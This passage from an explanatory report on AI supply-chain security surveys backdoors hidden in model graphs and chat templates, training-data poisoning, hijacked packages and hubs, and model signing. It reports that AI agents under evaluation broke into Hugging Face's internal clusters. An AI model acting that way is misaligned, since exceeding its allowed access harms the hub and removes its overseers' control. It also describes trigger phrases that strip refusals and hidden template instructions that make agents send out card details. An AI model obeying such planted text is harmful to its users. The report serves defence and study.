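The researchers then simulated a cautious victim who discards all the weights and retrains the model on photographs of faces. Retraining removed two backdoors stored in weights but not the one in the architecture, and the retrained model labeled every face as Will Smith when the checkerboard was present. Retraining can't alter the backdoor's path because it contains no trainable weights. Later layers could learn to cancel its effect only if something activated it during training, and clean pictures rarely do. This design gives the attacker less control, however, because it can cause errors but the attacker can't choose which ones.

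*A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models* (2024), from the security company HiddenLayer, introduced ShadowLogic, which adds backdoor logic to a finished model. Because the attacker knows what each output means, they can choose which wrong answer the model gives. HiddenLayer made one classifier label any picture with a pure red patch as a tench, a kind of fish, and made an object detector overlook people whenever a cup was in view.

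In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) used the method to remove a language model's refusals. They ran 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts through each model, averaged its internal values for each group, and took the difference as a direction linked to refusing. They stored this direction in the graph, which applies it only after a trigger phrase. On harmful requests, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 mini and 70% for Llama 3.2 3B, and responses took only 1.2% longer. The attack would benefit someone who knows the phrase and wants to misuse a service that another company runs.

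Ring and Divyanshu (2025), in *Persistent Backdoors*, compared a graph backdoor with an ordinary one in a small model that detects people. A red square was supposed to make the model report that nobody was there:

| Model | Accuracy on normal images | Success rate with the red square |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Graph backdoor | 76.8% | 100% |
| Graph backdoor, after fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |
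| Backdoor in weights | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Backdoor in weights, after fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |

Fine-tuning removed the backdoor in the weights. The 35.7% score is about what the clean model gets by mistake. The test used one small image model, and HiddenLayer sells a scanner for the problem. Childress and colleagues describe a supporting study by Langford and colleagues, in which an architectural backdoor kept a 96.2% success rate after complete retraining on the large ImageNet dataset. Schulz and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors in language models survive fine-tuning.

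These attacks require the victim to keep the attacker's graph. Loading only the weights into a trusted copy of the architecture should exclude the added logic.

Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing the whole graph, keeping a public registry of hashes for trusted releases, and comparing graphs before each deployment. A search for conditional steps would miss their trigger test, which they disguised as ordinary matrix multiplication, but comparing the graph with the original would still show the extra operations. Without an original, someone has to judge whether an unusual structure is malicious, and people are bad at this. In Langford and colleagues' study, 37% of professional reviewers noticed the added part. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues argue in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) that detection is even harder in models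 that handle both images and text, because these combine several modules.

Protect AI's automated scanner, Guardian, has flagged files on Hugging Face for architectural backdoors, but Childress and colleagues know of no public analysis showing that any of them can be triggered. Graph inspection can't find a change that is only in the weights. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes an attacked image model whose graph has the same 49 operations in the same order as the clean model's. Anyone who has the clean file's hash could detect that change by hashing the entire file.

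### Instructions hidden in chat templates

A chat template runs each time a language model prepares a reply, and it can contain conditions, which honest developers use for features such as tool calls. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to a template to check the user's latest message for a phrase. If the phrase is there, the template puts an instruction at the top of the system prompt, which models treat as the most authoritative part of their input. The chat window doesn't show this instruction. If the phrase is absent, the template produces the same text as the original.

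In the main test, the trigger phrase was "please answer precisely", and the instruction hidden in the template was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy across 18 models fell from 90% to 15%. One model, asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, answered a doctor instead of a priest. Accuracy changed little when the phrase was used with a clean template or the altered template was used without the phrase. Three of the models gave similar results in all four programs used to run them. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same kind of attack on models that classify text.

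The consequences are worse when the model is an agent that can act. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent a template that activated when a payment form appeared. In all four trials, the agent sent the card details to the researchers' server before completing the purchase normally. Results on two benchmarks, totaling 3,868 runs, were mixed. On AgentDojo, the attack succeeded in 61% and 69% of cases with two models but in 19% with Qwen3-8B, which often ran out of space while reasoning or attended only to the user's task. Most defenses against malicious instructions in web pages and emails had no effect, because the template adds its instruction in a more trusted place. One defense cut the success rate on the other benchmark from 83% to 36% for one model, but left the agent unable to do its normal work.

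The altered files passed Hugging Face's security scans, which did not check for this kind of change. Running templates in a restricted environment doesn't help, because templates are supposed to add text. Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing a file's template with the one the original developer published. That works well when an original exists, but many companies have good reasons to customize templates, and the comparison would flag every change. Scanners could look for templates that test the user's words and then add a new system instruction, though an attacker can encode the condition or split it up. Human review may be practical for hubs, since in April 2026 Hugging Face had only 3,130 distinct templates across about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files.

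### The Malspark scan

Real attackers were using the technique by November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November for the Malspark project. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of these had GGUF files. Düzgün found five malicious models from two accounts, about one per 45,000 GGUF repositories.

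The account Mir2k uploaded two of the models with a Windows program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that software running GGUF models never reads. The program gives an outsider control of the computer and steals passwords. Both templates were clean at first. On 26 November the account replaced them with versions that made the model begin every reply with a command. If the user ran the command, it would extract the program from the model file and start it. The other account, timdedid, published three models aimed at agents. When a message contained the words "What is", the template added an instruction for the agent to download and run a script.

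The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, as Düzgün's report notes, so the word "victims" in its title overstates the evidence. According to ThreatRoundup, loading the files did no harm. A user had to paste the command into a terminal or give an agent permission to run commands. The Mir2k models account for 1,946 of the downloads, and any copy downloaded before 26 November had the program but not the instruction to start it.

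The scan's count is a minimum, because it covered only models still online and could have missed better disguised templates. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an identical copy of one file still available that day on Ollama, another service for distributing models. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, checks templates and attached data, and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. Users can also set their software to use a template they have reviewed instead of the one in the file.

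### Poisoned training data

When an attacker poisons a public dataset, developers who train on it produce the bad model themselves, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to download one. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to poison such datasets.

In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys expired domains that appear in a dataset's list of web addresses, so that people who download the dataset later get different images from the ones the publisher saw. Carlini and colleagues estimated that in 2022 an attacker could have spent $60 on expired domains and controlled 0.01% of the roughly 400 million captioned images listed in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Earlier work had found that poisoning this share of a dataset was enough to plant a backdoor in a model that matches images with text.

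Hashes published with the list let a downloader reject replaced images. But a hash also changes when a website resizes or recompresses an image, so strict checking throws away good data.

Frontrunning works on sources that anyone may edit and that publishers copy on a schedule, such as Wikipedia. Moderators remove most vandalism quickly, but an attacker who can predict when an article will be copied into a snapshot can edit it just beforehand. The snapshot keeps the bad version even if a moderator corrects the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to review them. Random order forces the attacker to keep bad edits online for longer, which makes them easier to catch, but it doesn't stop a subtle change that no moderator notices.

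*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on proportionally more text, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack was unreliable. These results contradict the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which had led developers to believe that large datasets protected them.

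The backdoor in the main experiment only made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and the result may not hold for much larger models or more complicated behavior. Further training on clean data also weakened the backdoor. An attacker still has to get the poisoned documents past the developer's filters, but one person could easily write 250 of them. Defenders can look for training examples that produce unusual internal values in the model, a method called spectral signatures. But with so few poisoned documents among many millions, even a very low rate of false alarms would flag far more clean documents than poisoned ones.

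### Code-completion models

Code-completion models learn from public repositories, where anyone can publish. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2021) added a few crafted files to the training data of two such models, which then recommended insecure choices, such as an encryption mode that leaves patterns in the data visible. They could also target the attack so that a model made these suggestions mostly to one developer or in one project's files. The defenses they tried were largely ineffective.

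Running a security checker over the training files can find insecure code for removal, but such checkers ignore comments and documentation. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) put the poison there. It also left out the most suspicious part of the insecure code and trained the model to fill it in from the surrounding text. Checking the code a model suggests before anyone uses it avoids the need to find the poison, but it catches only the kinds of weakness that the checker is designed to detect.

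## Compromised packages, accounts, model hubs and servers

Most machine learning code begins by importing packages. Python's installer, pip, downloads them from an index, usually the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can publish. Packages are programs that people install to run, so an attacker who controls what an index delivers can get malicious code run without finding a gap in a file format or training a backdoor.

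### torchtriton: one name in two indexes

PyTorch's developers publish a test version of the framework every night. In 2022 they kept these nightly builds on their own package index, along with torchtriton, a package the builds depended on. They had not registered the name torchtriton on PyPI, and in December someone else registered it there and uploaded a malicious package.

People who installed a nightly build usually told pip to search both PyTorch's index and PyPI. Pip pools the packages it finds, without giving either index priority, and normally installs the one with the highest version number. If PyTorch's index offers version 2 of a package and a stranger has uploaded a version 3 to PyPI under the same name, the user gets the stranger's package. PyTorch (2022) described the effect more simply, as PyPI taking precedence. This kind of attack is known as dependency confusion. The PyTorch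 attack affected people who installed Linux nightly builds with pip between 25 and 30 December, but not users of the stable release.

The malicious program ran when other code imported the package. PyTorch did not import it by default, so some people who installed the impostor probably never ran it. Where it did run, it collected the username, the machine's name, environment variables (where developers often keep passwords), the contents of the SSH key folder and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more. It then sent this data out in encrypted DNS queries. DNS queries are the lookups that turn website names into addresses, and many firewalls let them through.

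PyTorch's team learned of the package on 30 December. They removed every nightly build that depended on torchtriton, renamed the dependency pytorch-triton, and registered a dummy package under the new name on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack. They also asked PyPI to delete the malicious version and give them ownership of the old name.

According to Wiz (2022), the person who uploaded the package denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Outsiders cannot verify the deletion, and demonstrating the flaw did not require taking other people's SSH keys.

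Reserving one package name on PyPI is easy, but reserving hundreds is tedious, so a company with that many private packages can instead point pip at a single index it controls. Pinning each package to a hash also works because an impostor's file can't match the real file's hash. Pinning only the version number is weaker because an impostor can use the same number.

### Ultralytics: a clean repository and a poisoned release

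The attack on Ultralytics, the company behind recent YOLO image models, used the company's genuine package rather than one with a lookalike name. Between 4 and 7 December 2024, users who installed `ultralytics` got a program that mined cryptocurrency on their machines.

The attacker first exploited one of the project's GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs. This workflow tidied the formatting of pull requests, which are changes that outsiders propose. Its trigger, `pull_request_target`, runs a job with the project's own privileges even when a stranger opened the pull request. The workflow also inserted the name of the stranger's branch directly into a system command. Snyk explains that an account called openimbot opened two pull requests from branches whose names contained commands, and GitHub's machine ran those commands without a maintainer having to accept or read the changes.

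Those commands stole access tokens and altered the build cache, a store of downloaded files that later jobs reuse to save time. When the maintainers published versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, the release workflow built the altered files from the cache into the package. The source code on GitHub was still clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. Gooding (2024) reports in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* that users caught the problem by comparing the published package with the source. One user complained of a processor running at 100%.

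The maintainers then released versions they believed were clean, but two more malicious ones, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, followed. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces these to a password-like API token that the workflow could still read. Ultralytics had already switched to Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI gives an approved workflow a short-lived credential, but nobody had revoked the old token, which was probably left over from before the switch. The attacker could therefore upload packages without touching the repaired workflow.

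Investigators could distinguish the two routes because Trusted Publishing produces attestations, signed records of which workflow published a file. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had attestations, so investigators knew to look for the fault in the repository or the build. The later versions had none, and no activity in the repository matched them.

*Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the four versions were available for more than 12 hours in total. The miner's heavy use of processing power probably helped users notice it. A program that copied passwords once and then deleted itself might have gone undetected for longer.

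### LiteLLM, twice in 2026

LiteLLM lets a program reach many companies' language models through one interface, so the machines that run it often hold API keys for all of them. Attackers published malicious versions of it in March and October 2026.

The March attack began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. Akamai (2026) reports that attackers stole a token from Trivy's developers by exploiting a misconfigured `pull_request_target` workflow, the same type of trigger as in the Ultralytics attack. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their build system, where it exposed their PyPI token. The attackers used that token to upload LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. Both versions stole passwords, SSH keys and cloud credentials.

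PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the LiteLLM package in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before administrators blocked it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer figure is more credible because its staff run the index and publish a breakdown: 1 hour 19 minutes until the first user report, then 1 hour 12 minutes until the block. PyPI estimates from LiteLLM's usual rate of installation that 40% to 50% of installs had no pinned version and took the latest. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which pinned its dependencies, was unaffected.

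LiteLLM's team adopted Trusted Publishing after that. In October the attackers took over the release process itself, and Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, give an unusually frank account of how:

1. On 27 May an employee accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for coding agents. The team removed the key from view and marked it for revocation, but nobody revoked it.
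2. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organization.
3. With that token the attacker ran workflows that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository, but couldn't get the change approved. The owner's token allowed the attacker to switch off the restriction.
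5. On 21 October the attacker started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

Approval normally required a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The team had relaxed this rule the same week to speed up bug fixes. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, so keeping it would have made the attack more visible but might not have stopped it.

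LiteLLM 1.107.0 stayed on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters, and the Docker images for nearly an hour longer. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, explains that one file in the package made the credential stealer run whenever any Python program started, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. Docker users who followed the "latest" label got the malicious image this time.

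### Short attacks, pinning and waiting

Attackers have repeatedly hijacked popular AI packages for brief periods. The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) describes a 42-minute hijack of PyTorch Lightning, a library for organizing training code. In November 2026, attackers pushed two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework in roughly half an hour, according to Fadilpašić's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked to push login-stealing* (2026).

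Because these releases disappear so quickly, users can avoid most of them by waiting. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore anything published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both LiteLLM attacks. It would have only partly protected users against torchtriton, because PyTorch's team didn't learn of the package until 30 December, the last day of the affected period. A cooldown works only if somebody else finds the malware during the wait. It also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a scanner that lets those through.

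PyPI also recommends lock files, which record the exact version and hash of every dependency. The common command `pip freeze` doesn't produce one, because it lists versions without hashes. A developer who updates the lock file while a malicious version is available on PyPI will still lock it in.

### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a name that models tend to invent and publishes malware under it. MITRE's *AI Software* includes such names among the targets of supply chain attacks.

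*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) is the largest measurement of how often models recommend packages that don't exist. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and checked every recommended package against the real indexes. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

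A made-up package name is useful to an attacker only if models keep generating it. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced such a name and ran each ten more times. The name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore find the names that recur by repeatedly asking a model the questions developers ask.

Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security had already registered an empty package called `huggingface-cli`, a name that models had invented, to see whether anyone would install it. It drew more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of these may have come from automated copying of the package index, but Lanyado also found the name in installation instructions that Alibaba had published.

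A later study, *Importing Phantoms* (2025), found that the rate at which models invent package names varies with the programming language, and that models with better coding scores invent fewer. All the models in these studies are now far out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. A coding agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can correct itself, but if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent sees no error.

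### Accounts and names on model hubs

A model hub identifies a publisher by an account name, and a token with write access lets its holder publish under that name. In 2023 Lasso Security searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face for tokens that developers had left there by mistake. It found more than 1,600 that still worked, 655 of them with write access. Some gave control of the accounts behind Llama 2, BLOOM and Pythia, three widely used families of language models. An attacker with one of these tokens could have replaced a model in its official location, so users would not have seen a misspelled name like the one that exposed PoisonGPT.

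Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in 2025 that an attacker may not need a token. When a developer deletes a Hugging Face account, its name can become available again. If someone else registers it, programs that refer to a model as "account/model" will download whatever the new owner puts there. Transferring a model to another account can create a similar problem. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, but the redirect stops working if someone registers the old account name and creates a model with the same name.

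Unit 42 researchers found models in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry whose original Hugging Face accounts no longer existed. They registered the account names, uploaded models that opened a connection back to them, and gained access to the environments that ran these models. Google began checking daily for abandoned names. Users can protect themselves by pinning a model to a specific commit, which is a fixed version of its repository, or by keeping their own copy.

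Many attackers simply open a new account. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes a campaign that Pluto Security uncovered, in which seven accounts published 31 repositories, starting in September 2026. The repositories posed as small test versions of Alibaba's language model Qwen2 and targeted owners of servers with graphics chips. If a user allowed remote code scripts to run, the scripts installed a cryptocurrency miner, and some versions also opened a backdoor into the server. Hugging Face's scanners missed the scripts. After the hub removed the first accounts, the attacker returned within days with 19 more repositories.

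The most popular fake, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model and was downloaded 28,412 times. That count may overstate the number of victims, because a server may download a model every time it restarts, and an attacker can script repeated downloads to make the model look trustworthy. Pluto estimates that the main wallet earned about $5,000, which also suggests a modest operation but doesn't show how many machines the backdoors reached.

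### Ray and MLflow servers

Companies often train and run models on clusters of machines, and an attacker who controls a cluster can steal a model or alter it before release. Ray, an open-source system from Anyscale, distributes work across a cluster. Its Jobs interface runs code that users submit, and for years it required no password.

Researchers reported this as a vulnerability in 2023 (CVE-2023-48022). Anyscale disputed it, arguing that Ray is meant to run submitted code and that its documentation told users to keep clusters inside a trusted network. The official record therefore marked the vulnerability as disputed, and some security scanners didn't alert users to it.

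In March 2024 Oligo Security reported that attackers had been using the interface for about seven months, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters. The attackers mined cryptocurrency and could take database passwords and tokens for OpenAI and Hugging Face, which could have led to further attacks on models and accounts.

Anyscale's position is defensible for a cluster that outsiders cannot reach, but it meant that a single configuration mistake could give strangers control. In November 2025 Oligo described a later wave of attacks, ShadowRay 2.0, in which attackers used Ray's scheduling features to spread their miner and made infected clusters search for other exposed ones. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, whether or not they were infected. Ray has since added optional token authentication.

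MLflow is an open-source tool for tracking experiments and storing models. When a user registers a model, MLflow records the location of its files. The server originally didn't properly restrict that location to the model store (CVE-2023-1177), so anyone who could reach an unprotected server could register a "model" located elsewhere on the machine and read the files there. These could include the cloud credentials that protect the company's real models. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2.2.1.

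### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Even a careful user depends on the security of the hub's own machines. In July 2026 intruders got into Hugging Face by uploading a malicious dataset. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the dataset exploited two weaknesses in the systems that process uploads: a loader that could run remote code, and a configuration file whose contents the system executed as a template. The malicious code ran on one processing machine. From there the intruders gained control of the underlying server, collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

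An autonomous system of AI agents carried out the intrusion, and the company's investigators reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI later identified the agents as its own models, which it had been evaluating.

The intruders accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had changed public models, datasets or applications, and it verified that its container images and published packages were clean. The company gave this account a few days after the discovery, while it was still assessing whether customer data was involved. It revoked the affected credentials and advised users to replace their tokens. Users who had recorded their models' hashes before July could also have checked for changes independently.

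### What a signature can prove

A published hash is useful only if the attacker can't replace it along with the file. Model signing addresses this. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of its Model Signing tool in April 2025. The tool computes a hash for each file in a model's folder and lists them in a manifest. For the insurer's base model, with shortened hashes, a simplified manifest might be:

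```text
config.json            4be1...07c9
model.safetensors      9f2c...e41b
tokenizer.json         71d0...b3f8
chat_template.jinja    c830...5d12
```

The developer signs the manifest, so one signature covers the whole folder. If someone later edits the chat template, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest and verification fails. If they edit the manifest too, the signature check fails.

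A user still has to know whose signature to expect. Developers can sign with ordinary keys, but they have to store them safely, and users have to find the right ones. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The developer logs in with an existing identity, such as an email account or GitHub workflow, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a temporary key and expires within minutes. The developer's software signs the manifest, records the signature in a public log that nobody can alter without detection, and discards the key. Users check the signature against the identity they expect, and developers can watch the log for signatures they didn't make.

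NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and Google has worked on bringing the method to Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. PyPI's attestations also use Sigstore. The incidents above show how much a check of this kind could have caught, assuming that the real developers signed their work and users insisted on the right identity:

| Incident | Result of the check |
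|---|---|
| torchtriton | Fails, because the impostor has no signature from PyTorch |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Passes, because the official workflow published them |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | Fails, because they have no attestation |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Fails, because the attackers bypassed the official workflow |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Passes, because the official pipeline signed the release |
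| Model replaced with a stolen hub token | Fails, unless the thief can also sign as the developer |
| Re-registered hub account | Fails, because the new owner has a different identity |
| Fake Qwen2 models | Passes if the user accepts the attacker's own identity |

Checking a signature reveals whether a file was swapped after signing, but it doesn't show that the publisher is honest or that the build was clean. A malicious file can have a valid signature and an accurate bill of materials.

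The October attack on LiteLLM showed that a signed release can still be malicious. Its developers had begun signing their Docker images with a stored key after March, but LiteLLM acknowledges that in October its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release. The developers replaced the key two days later and moved to signing without a stored key in November. Attackers can no longer copy a stored key, but one who controls the release workflow can still use it to sign malicious releases.
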